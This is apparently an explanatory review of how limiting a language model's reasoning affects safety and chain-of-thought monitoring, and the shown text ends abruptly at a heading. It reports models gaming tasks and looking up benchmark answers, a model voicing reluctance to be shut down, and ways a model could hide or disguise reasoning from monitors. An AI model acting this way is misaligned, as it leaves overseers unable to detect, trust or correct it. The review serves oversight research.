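# Restricting a model's reasoning to make it safer, and the cost to legibility

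## What does it mean to read a model's reasoning, and how can it be restricted?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question or take an action. They split the problem into parts, try an approach, check the result and sometimes start over. Researchers at first got chains of thought by asking ordinary chat models to work step by step. Since 2024, developers have trained models to write them, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the final answer and training makes the text that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way are called reasoning models.

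The chain of thought also lets people oversee a model. A monitor, usually another model but sometimes a person, reads it and flags signs of cheating, deception or a plan to go beyond the model's instructions. But developers have reasons to limit what a model writes. Long reasoning is slow and expensive, some reasoning is unfit for customers to see, and a model that reasons less may be less able to do harm. Whether such a limit lowers risk depends on what the text contributes to the model's computation.

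### A fixed amount of work for each token

Nearly all leading models use the transformer, a neural network built as a stack of layers. To produce one token, the model runs the text so far through the stack once, from the first layer to the last, in what is called a forward pass. Each layer takes numbers from the previous layer, combines them with information from earlier positions in the text, and passes the result to the next layer. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system draws one, adds it to the text, and starts the next pass.

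Within a pass, information only moves from earlier layers to later ones. A result from layer 50 can be processed again by layer 10 only if the model writes a token that carries it, which the next pass takes in at the first layer. A single pass can therefore do a vast number of operations in parallel, but only a limited number in sequence.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify that limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations and define its opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations from one readable token to the next. Making a network wider adds little to this depth, because a circuit can sum n numbers in about log₂ n rounds by adding pairs in parallel. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter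 version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, which is about 2.6 times as many operations for 27 times the parameters.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximation for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the width of the network and S the length of the text in tokens. An imaginary model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 operations to that depth. Most importantly, a model reasoning in ordinary text has the same opaque depth over an answer of any length as in a single pass. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning allow ten thousand passes in a row, but no stretch of unwritten reasoning is longer than one pass.

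*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) provides a theoretical counterpart. Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a narrow class called AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle however long the input grows. With T written steps, the same kind of transformer can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of T gates can solve. Consistent with the theory, written steps dramatically raised accuracy in experiments on tasks such as repeated squaring, where each step needs the result of the one before, especially for models with few layers. The theoretical results describe what happens as inputs grow, however, and do not show when a particular model needs written steps for a particular task.

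A model can do an easy task, such as recalling a fact or working through a couple of steps, in one pass. It can therefore settle the answer before it writes any reasoning, and whatever it writes may be a justification after the fact. What counts as easy also changes from model to model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining to stronger reasoning without written steps. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

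Changes in architecture could move the boundary much further. A looped transformer runs information through the same layers several times before producing a token. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal state, not a token, into the next pass, so the opaque depth grows with every step. Fortune (2026) wrote that reports of a looped design in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had concerned safety researchers. OpenAI staff replied that the company had limited the looping. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of its current frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues find this compatible with Astra being two or three times as deep as the models just before it.

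### Reasoning that a model needs to write

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations have considered what this means for oversight. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its text. The model cannot finish some tasks without writing out its reasoning, while on others it tends to write its reasoning out but could do the task without it.

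A transformer's architecture forces it to use the chain of thought as working memory when a task is hard enough. Korbak and colleagues add that humans can by default understand what it writes there, and they call the two claims together the externalised reasoning property. The second claim has a weaker basis because it depends on a habit. Pretraining on human text gives a model a strong tendency to use words in their usual senses, but nothing in the architecture prevents it from giving them other meanings that no reader could decode.

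Models that exploit a flaw in a test often write something like "Let's hack" first, which has helped researchers catch them. Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how often models write such reasoning because they need it to do the task and how often they write it out of habit. The difference matters when restricting reasoning. A model that needs the text will fail at the task without it, but a model that writes out of habit may behave exactly as before, leaving the monitor nothing to read.

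The safety benefit of reading a model's reasoning therefore depends largely on whether the most damaging actions are hard enough that the model has to write its reasoning out. Korbak and colleagues think that many are. A model that tried to copy itself out of a company's servers, or to sabotage a project without anyone noticing, would have to plan ahead, which takes many steps of reasoning in sequence. They also give reasons for doubt. Some dangerous actions take little thought, particularly once people routinely give models high-stakes work. Even when a model has to write some of its reasoning, it could write only the harmless part. A model that has learned that its reasoning is monitored might also stop writing reasoning it doesn't need to write, or disguise what it has to write.

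Their paper calls this form of oversight fragile and describes several ways it could be lost. Much heavier reinforcement learning could pull the text away from readable English. Developers could reward the text directly for being short, tidy or inoffensive. Training on the final answers could reshape the reasoning indirectly, since the same network produces both. Developers could also adopt one of the new architectures. The paper recommends that developers measure how well monitors can read each model, publish the results, and give them weight in decisions, for instance by returning to an earlier version of a model if the later one is harder to read. It accepts that a developer might reasonably supervise the reasoning if this made a model much better behaved and reduced visibility only a little.

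### Four properties of written reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour from what it gets to see. A more capable monitor raises monitorability, and so does a model whose reasoning is easier to follow. The property can be harmless, such as whether the model used a hint. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a model is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. The monitor may read the model's actions, its chain of thought or both.

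Legibility and coverage describe the text itself. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score each from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the person who asked the question can follow the reasoning, in the language of the question. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the steps that person would need to reach the same output. The two scores are independent, so a complete proof in Chinese, written for a user who asked in English, gets 0 for legibility but can still get 4 for coverage. Emmons and colleagues had a model grade the correct solutions of five reasoning models on difficult benchmarks. Average legibility ran from 97% to almost 100% of the maximum, and average coverage from 95% to 99%. These results, from 2025 models reasoning at length on hard problems, show how legible and complete the text can be before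 anyone restricts it.

Faithfulness is how accurately the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to check this directly, so researchers infer it from the model's behaviour.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model's explanation has some of these properties but not others. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it carried straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 answered that it should carry on, and explained that with equal numbers on both sides it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that carrying on would kill the women, GPT-5.2 answered that the vehicle should swerve. The first explanation is legible, and it has full coverage,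 since anyone who accepts the principle reaches the same answer. But it is not faithful, because the answer depended on the sex of the victims. Its monitorability depends on what a monitor is looking for. A monitor looking for signs that the model had compared the numbers of deaths would find them, but one looking for bias by sex would find nothing.

### Two ways to put a number on it

A monitor can be right in two ways. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad cases that it flags, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. The measure called g-mean² is the square of their geometric mean, which is simply their product:

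g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags 80% of bad cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. One that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Flagging half of all cases at random scores 0.25, so a score near 0.25 doesn't show that the monitor's flags reflect anything in the text.

Many tests plant a cue, such as a remark in a medical question that most colleagues favour a certain wrong answer, and then check whether the monitor can tell that the cue swayed the model. These tests can't label which answers the cue caused, because the model might have given the same wrong answer anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the formula for this situation. Suppose a model gives the cued answer 60% of the time with the cue and 20% of the time without it. Then at least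 (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60, or two thirds, of the cued answers are due to the cue, and a good monitor should flag at least that share of them. If it flags half, its true positive rate counts as 0.50 / 0.667 = 0.75. The true negative rate is the geometric mean of the rates with and without the cue. If both are 0.90, g-mean² is 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675. The method is lenient in that a monitor gets full credit for flagging the right proportion of cued answers even when it picks out the wrong ones.

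The measure for faithfulness is normalised simulatability gain, which Mayne and colleagues introduced. A second model, the predictor, sees a question together with the first model's answer, and guesses how the first model will answer a similar question. It guesses once without the written reasoning and once with it. If a_no and a_cot are the shares of correct guesses, then

gain = (a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no)

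For Olmo3-7B, a small open reasoning model, Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that predictors were right 64.18% of the time without the reasoning and 77.92% with it. The gain is the increase of 13.74 points divided by the 35.82 points of possible improvement, or about 0.38. Mayne and colleagues measured gains between 0.11 and 0.37 for the explanations of 18 models. A negative gain would mean that the explanations misled the predictor.

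A perfect score of 1 is usually out of reach because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. If a model gives its usual answer 60% of the time, no predictor can do better than 60%. For Olmo3-7B, a predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would reach a gain of only 0.73. The gain can therefore drop because the model has become less consistent, even if the quality of its text has not changed. That is one reason to measure both faithfulness and monitorability. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models to write less, faithfulness fell in most settings while monitorability mostly held.

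### Reasoning effort and the other restrictions

The most familiar restriction is a setting in the menu. Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it answers, commonly with labels such as low, medium and high. As Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, the menu choice may do no more than add a line to the instructions at the start of the conversation, as it does in OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. The line works because the model has met it in training. A developer can show the model examples of short reasoning under a "low" label and long reasoning under a "high" one, or can charge for tokens during reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab took the second route with its Inkling model, which accepts an effort level between 0 and 1. The company has not published the formula, but it presumably resembles this:

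reward = correctness − λ(e) × number of tokens

An effort setting is often a length penalty that the user can adjust. The penalty per token, λ, is high when the requested effort e is low. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and λ is 0.0001. Using 4,000 tokens instead of 1,000 adds 0.3 to the penalty, so the extra tokens increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points.

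Cruder controls turn reasoning off or cut it short. Alibaba's Qwen3 has an off switch that puts an empty reasoning section at the start of the reply, so the model goes straight to its answer. For NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a user can set a token budget. If the model is still reasoning near the limit, the software closes the reasoning section and makes the model answer. The model may therefore stop partway through its reasoning, since it has not necessarily learned to reason briefly.

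The restrictions under comparison here are these:

- A user or developer can choose a lower reasoning effort, so that the model thinks less before it answers.
- A developer can apply a length penalty in training, which gives longer reasoning a lower reward.
- A developer can suppress the written reasoning, by switching it off or by training the model to do the steps internally.
- A developer can penalise particular thoughts, such as a stated plan to cheat, when they appear in the reasoning.
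- A provider can hide the reasoning from users and show them a summary or nothing at all.
- A developer can use unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge.
- Whoever deploys the model can take away tools such as web search or the ability to run code.
- They can also use a smaller model, often one made by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of another model.

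### What a restriction changes

The same test applies to every item on the list. Does the restriction change what the model can do, what it tends to do, or only what an overseer can see? Each possibility calls for different evidence. To show that an ability has gone, someone has to try hard to bring it out, with the restriction in place, and fail. A change in tendency should appear as fewer bad actions in situations where the model could still carry them out. If only the view has changed, the model behaves as before and the monitor's score drops. One restriction can have all three effects at once, which is why it helps to write down how they combine:

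undetected harm = attempt rate × miss rate × damage

The attempt rate is the share of tasks in which the model tries something harmful. The miss rate is the share of those attempts that get past every monitor, including monitors that read only actions. Damage is the average harm from an attempt that gets through. If the model loses an ability, the attempt rate or the damage can fall. A change in the model's tendencies mainly lowers the attempt rate, and a loss of visibility raises the miss rate.

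Suppose a model makes 20 harmful attempts in 10,000 tasks and its monitors miss 10% of them, so two go undetected. Restricting the model's reasoning then halves the attempts to 10, but the monitors have less to read and now miss 40%, so four go undetected. The model's actions have improved, but undetected harm has doubled, assuming each attempt does equal damage. Undetected harm would have stayed the same if the monitors had missed 20% after the restriction.

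Restricting a model's reasoning could prevent some harmful actions and make the rest harder to detect. Less reasoning makes it harder to plan a complicated harmful action, so some attempts never happen. It also leaves a monitor less text in which to notice the remaining attempts. In nearly every setting that OpenAI tested, monitors with access to the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. The remaining attempts are also likely to be the ones that needed the least written reasoning, so the miss rate measured before the restriction is probably too low for them.

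The formula doesn't account for false alarms, which g-mean² counts. It also leaves out what developers learn from the reasoning when no harm is under way, such as early signs of an unwanted goal or signs that the model has recognised a test. The attempt rate is also hard to measure fairly. If researchers count attempts by reading the chain of thought, a restriction that only removes the evidence will look like one that has improved the model's behaviour. They therefore have to count attempts using something the restriction doesn't affect, such as the files the model changed or the commands it ran.

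## Does a model behave more safely when it thinks less?

A limit on thinking makes complicated harmful actions harder to plan, and gives a model less time to find a loophole in its instructions or an excuse for breaking them. A developer might therefore impose one for safety even if it saved no money. But a model that answers at once has no chance to notice that a request is more dangerous than it looked, or to check a plan against its rules. Experiments support both arguments. They measure how often models act or answer badly, whether or not a monitor would have caught it. The next section covers how shorter reasoning affects monitoring.

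### Tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse

More reasoning usually improves a model's answers, but Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which it makes them worse in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, measured here in reasoning tokens. Inverse scaling means that performance falls as test-time compute increases.

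The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they gave models instructions ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", plus a token budget or, for OpenAI's models, an effort setting. In the natural setup, they asked each question five times without mentioning length and ranked the responses from shortest to longest. The natural setup provides weaker evidence that length causes mistakes, because a model may write more when it is already confused.

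Some of the tasks were trivial counting questions. A prompt might say you have an apple and an orange, add some irrelevant statistics or Python code, and ask how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy dropped to 85–90% when the distraction was mathematical and to about 80% when it was code. DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% in the natural setup when the prompt contained five mathematical distractions. OpenAI's o3 was mostly unaffected by the distractions, but it did badly when a trivial question was worded like a famous paradox, apparently because it applied the paradox's memorised solution.

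Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on hours of study, which was the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples with real grades largely corrected this. On logic puzzles, longer responses were less accurate in the natural setup, but results were mixed in the controlled setup. Gema and colleagues designed or chose these tasks to expose such failures. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the same models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

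They also gave the models 15 sets of safety questions, including some on whether a model would accept changes to its goals. Most results were flat or noisy. The clearest trend came from a set called Survival Instinct, which has questions about how a model feels about being turned off. The share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek R1.

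Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny that it had a preference about its survival. With a large reasoning budget, it often described a reluctance to be shut down, while questioning whether the feeling was real or simulated. Only one model showed a consistent decline on this test, and a multiple-choice answer about being turned off is weak evidence of what a model would do to avoid shutdown.

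### Skipping the thinking stage

Limiting thought looks most effective in experiments that remove the thinking stage altogether. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, sent harmful requests to six smaller models that DeepSeek had made by distillation from R1. They compared the models' default behaviour with three other settings:

- ZeroThink gives the model an empty reasoning section, as Qwen3's off switch does.
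- LessThink fills the section with a short remark that the model can answer without thinking much.
- MoreThink keeps the model reasoning until it has tried to stop ten times or has written 10,000 tokens.

A classifier then judged whether each response was safe. The requests came from StrongReject, a set of 310 that violate typical safety policies, and WildJailbreak, from which the researchers drew 250 written to get around a model's safety training. The table gives the percentage of safe responses for two of the models, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

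| Model and requests | Default | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, StrongReject | 36.4 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 42.2 |
| R1-7B, WildJailbreak | 49.6 | 89.2 | 64.0 | 52.0 |
| R1-70B, StrongReject | 55.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 86.9 |
| R1-70B, WildJailbreak | 67.2 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 73.6 |

ZeroThink improved safety by far the most. But MoreThink was also safer than the default for all six models on both sets, so safety did not simply fall as reasoning got longer.

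The scoring probably makes ZeroThink look safer than it is. Jiang and colleagues judged the reasoning and the answer together, and an empty reasoning section can't contain anything unsafe. When they judged the two parts separately, 22.4% of the default responses to StrongReject combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer. Both sets also consist entirely of harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

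Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, therefore tested harmless requests as well. They gave four open models about 2,500 harmful and 2,900 harmless prompts, and sampled 32 answers to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off. For 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, the majority decision to refuse or comply was the same either way. On the remaining prompts, turning thinking off made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply with fewer of the harmful requests but refuse more of the harmless ones. It had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

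The decision to refuse or comply seems to come early. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76–88%, where guessing would give 50%. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations seldom led to different decisions. Some of the reasoning went back and forth between arguments for refusing and complying, but 71–92% of these swings had no statistically significant effect on the decision.

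Other comparisons of Qwen3 models with thinking on and off have found smaller and less consistent effects than ZeroThink did. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), turning thinking on raised the share of harmful answers to 2,000 WildJailbreak requests from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14-billion one and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32-billion one. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that thinking made the smallest and largest (235-billion-parameter) Qwen3 models riskier but mid-sized ones safer. The two papers' results for mid-sized models are hard to reconcile, but with effects this modest, the choice of requests and the scoring method could easily determine whether thinking appears to make a model safer or riskier.

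### Where more reasoning helps

OpenAI researchers found a much clearer benefit from longer thinking when someone is trying to manipulate the model. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), they let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer without training them against that manipulation. On tasks with a clear right answer, attempts to mislead the models succeeded less often as reasoning increased, and in many cases they almost never succeeded at the highest levels.

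They also asked forty testers to make o1-preview break its content rules, without telling them how much reasoning it was using. The testers needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three middle levels. The benefit largely disappeared for ambiguous requests, where human judges often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules.

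In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a replication on 12 open models, with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Raising the budget increased how often QwQ-32B ignored stray instructions in its input from about 35% to about 75%. Refusals of openly harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget. These figures count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning text instead, longer reasoning was less safe in all their tests, which supports the suspicion that part of ZeroThink's advantage comes from the scoring method.

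Thinking also helps when the harm isn't obvious. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) covers requests whose harmful aim becomes clear only when the model combines information from different parts of a long text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b responded safely to 27.0% of them at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Going from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning for a smaller gain. For requests like these, setting the effort to low as a precaution would make the model considerably less safe.

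Reasoning seems to make models more honest, too. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would mean losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Models that had to choose immediately preferred the honest option about 80% of the time. Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models of several sizes were more likely to choose it if they reasoned first, and in general, the more sentences they wrote, the more honest they became. Gemini 3 Flash showed the same tendency. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

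The arguments in the model's reasoning don't fully explain this effect. When another model read the reasoning up to the point where the decision became apparent, it correctly predicted 97% of the honest choices but only 53% of the dishonest ones, which is about chance. Yuan and colleagues propose that dishonest answers are less stable than honest ones. Rewording the question, sampling a new answer and adding noise to the model's internal state each reversed dishonest answers more often than honest ones. Writing out reasoning may disturb the model in a similar way, so it tends to end up at the honest answer. The experiments measured which option a model recommended in a hypothetical situation, so they don't show how honest it would be about its own work.

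Thinking makes some weaknesses neither better nor worse. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B trusted sources with specious numbers about as much as sources with plausible ones, whether thinking was on or off.

### Reasoning and shortcuts

Specification gaming is a different kind of misbehaviour, in which a model gets a high score by doing something its developers or users did not intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests for it in eight settings. In one, the model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. The model games the task if it makes up a summary that passes the automatic check. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

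All six models with adjustable effort gamed their tasks more often at high effort than at low, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The effect was largest for OpenAI's models. This is the best support in these experiments for the idea that thinking less improves what a model tries to do, but every model had at least one setting in which more effort led to less gaming. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 also gamed at least as often with no reasoning as at any other level.

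How a model learned to reason appears to matter more than how much it reasons on a given task, and a lower effort setting does not undo that training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger link between effort and shortcuts in newer models. It tested eight current models on several benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks. In the benchmark's original version, an agent can find the official solution in the project's history. GPT-5.6-sol read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and blocked most internet access, the model still tried to look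 up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high, and the share of tasks it solved at extra-high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Looking up a solution defeats the purpose of a test of problem solving, though it is not always misconduct, since a programmer might reasonably do it at work.

### Why the results differ

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under pressure: it can tell instructions apart from other text, rules exist for the situation, it knows those rules, and it applies them to the case at hand. Their experiments showed that extra reasoning helps a model apply the rules, but did not address the other three conditions.

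That explains much of the pattern. A model told to ignore stray instructions already has the rule and only needs to recognise when it applies. Piecing together a harmful aim scattered across a long text takes work. Recognising an openly harmful request takes almost none, and the models have often settled on a response before they write anything. Ambiguous requests have no clear rule to apply, and more thinking can't supply one. When a task has a loophole, extra reasoning can help a model find the loophole as well as solve the task.

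The effect of more thinking also depends on how the model was trained. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to recall and apply its safety rules as they reason, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Several of the clearest cases in which more thinking led to safer answers involve OpenAI's models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes a similar but more general pattern, in which extra computation improves robustness more in models that training has already made robust.

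The distilled R1 models can reason but had little safety training. R1-70B gave less safe responses than the Llama model DeepSeek made it from. When Jiang and colleagues trained R1-7B on 40,000 examples of safe responses that included reasoning, its share of safe responses to StrongReject rose from 36.4% to 53.4%, and its score on a coding benchmark stayed at about 39%. Training on the same requests with safe answers from GPT-3.5, an older model that doesn't reason first, raised the share of safe responses to 95.2% but cut the coding score to 14.5%. As with ZeroThink, the method that improved safety more also lost much of the benefit of reasoning.

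The evidence is mixed on whether limiting reasoning improves what models try to do. OpenAI's models took fewer shortcuts at low effort. But with less reasoning, the models in the honesty experiments chose the dishonest option more often, and the Claude models gamed their tasks at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it. OpenAI's models may also have taken fewer shortcuts partly because they had fewer chances to. On tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, it took about half as many steps at low effort as at extra-high. Its attempts to look up answers fell by far more than half, though, so having fewer steps probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

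The effect on competence is clearer. A model that reasons less does worse on hard tasks, presumably including harmful ones. *SafeRBench* provides some direct evidence, finding that thinking made the largest Qwen3 model's unsafe answers easier to act on. Lower effort may therefore reduce the damage from each harmful attempt without reducing the number of attempts. None of these experiments tested whether low effort makes a model fail at a long harmful project, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

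### What lower effort costs

Restricting a model's reasoning to make it worse at harmful planning also makes it worse at useful work. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B solved 63% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition with thinking on and 24% with it off. Its responses still averaged 4,062 tokens with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with it on, so turning thinking off only partly suppressed its reasoning.

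An agent can also make up for missing reasoning by taking more actions. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-luna, with reasoning turned off, made an average of 21.5 calls to solve tasks that took it 5.4 calls at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. Turning reasoning off to make this agent more cautious would therefore make it take about four times as many steps.

Lowering effort often hurts performance less when it starts from the highest setting. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. Each task ran only once per setting, so the difference could be chance. On tasks it solved at every level, extra-high effort cost about 2.5 times as much as low. Sun and colleagues therefore tried starting every task at the lowest effort and repeating it at the highest only if the first attempt failed a check. Compared with always using the highest effort,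 this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on these tasks from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. The method needs a reliable check, which many real uses lack. It also reruns the failed tasks at the setting where GPT-5.6-sol was most likely to look up the answer.

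## What do overseers lose when a model is trained to write shorter reasoning?

Lowering a model's effort setting gives a monitor less text from the same network. Training a model to reason briefly, for example with a length penalty, changes the network itself, so it can alter what the model mentions and does at any reasoning length. Evidence about the effort setting therefore doesn't settle how such training affects oversight.

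### The same model at lower effort

OpenAI's December 2025 evaluation consists of 13 tests in 24 environments. In some tests, the researchers change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning for why the answer changed. Others use problems with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that can be solved only with certain theorems, and the monitor has to tell which steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a property of the result that the researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

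Models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor, and raising a model's effort setting consistently improved its monitorability score. A lower setting therefore makes a model harder to oversee, even if it behaves just as well. Scores also varied by topic and were very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can spot a model reasoning about how to please the user.

OpenAI recovered some of the lost information by asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint meaningfully, and showing the monitor the reasoning behind its replies. This helped most at low reasoning effort. Showing the monitor only the replies helped less, so the reasoning contained more useful information than the replies did.

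OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. The company had reasons to expect a worse result, including that a limit on time or tokens gives a model an incentive to reason less. But it studied only two runs, and it says that much larger ones might turn out differently. The results also cover each run as a whole, so they can't isolate the effect of a length penalty. To do that, researchers have to train copies of a model to be brief and compare them with the original.

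### Three ways to reward brevity

The reward determines which responses come under pressure to shrink. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, set a hard budget of L tokens. The training software cuts off every response at that point and marks what is left:

reward = 1 if a correct answer appears within the first L tokens, otherwise 0

If the token limit L is 4,000, a correct solution of 3,900 tokens gets the same reward as one of 500, and a correct solution of 4,100 gets none. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for shortening a response that already fits. Hou and colleagues lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000 tokens, to give the model time to adapt.

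Training with a length limit cut the average response on four maths benchmarks from 10,355 tokens to 3,574 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. Its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 57.4%. The larger QwQ-32B's average response fell from 8,763 tokens to 4,494, and it lost about three points of accuracy. The limit applies only during training, and the smaller model still wrote 5,631 tokens on average on the hardest of the four benchmarks.

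Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target in the prompt instead, as an instruction to think for a given number of tokens. The reward is

reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |target − length|

The model loses reward for writing either more or less than the target length. If the target is 1,000 tokens, a correct response of exactly that length earns a reward of 1, one of 2,000 tokens earns 0.7, and one of 400 tokens earns 0.82. On maths problems, the average length of the model's responses was within about 3% of the target.

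A variant treats the target length as a maximum. A correct response earns 0.5 if it is on target, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter, and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer. Developers have adopted the method for larger systems. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with exact targets and about 100 with maximum ones, ranging from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

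The Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI uses neither a limit nor a target. Its report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), describes a group-relative penalty, which compares each response with the model's other responses to the same problem:

length reward = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

Take three correct responses of 400, 800 and 1,200 tokens. The difference between the longest and the shortest is 800 tokens, so the scores are:

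- 400 tokens: 0.5 − 0/800 = 0.5
- 800 tokens: 0.5 − 400/800 = 0
- 1,200 tokens: 0.5 − 800/800 = −0.5

The software multiplies each score by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. With a weight of 0.2, the three responses would earn 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. A wrong response earns nothing for being short. Its length reward would be 0 at 400 tokens and still −0.5 at 1,200.

Responses of 400, 410 and 420 tokens would get the same three scores. A group-relative penalty therefore keeps favoring shorter responses however short they all become, whereas a hard budget has no further effect once responses fit within it. The Kimi Team found that the penalty could slow early training, so the team first trained the model without it.

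Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, also compare responses to the same problem, but they penalise only correct ones:

reward = correctness × (1 − α × s)

Here, s is close to 0 for a response much shorter than the average correct one, 0.5 for one of average length, and close to 1 for a much longer one. The developer chooses α, the strength of the penalty. At the highest setting used, 0.4, a correct response of average length earns 0.8. Even a very long correct response earns at least 0.6, which is always more than a wrong one earns.

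### What the model stops writing

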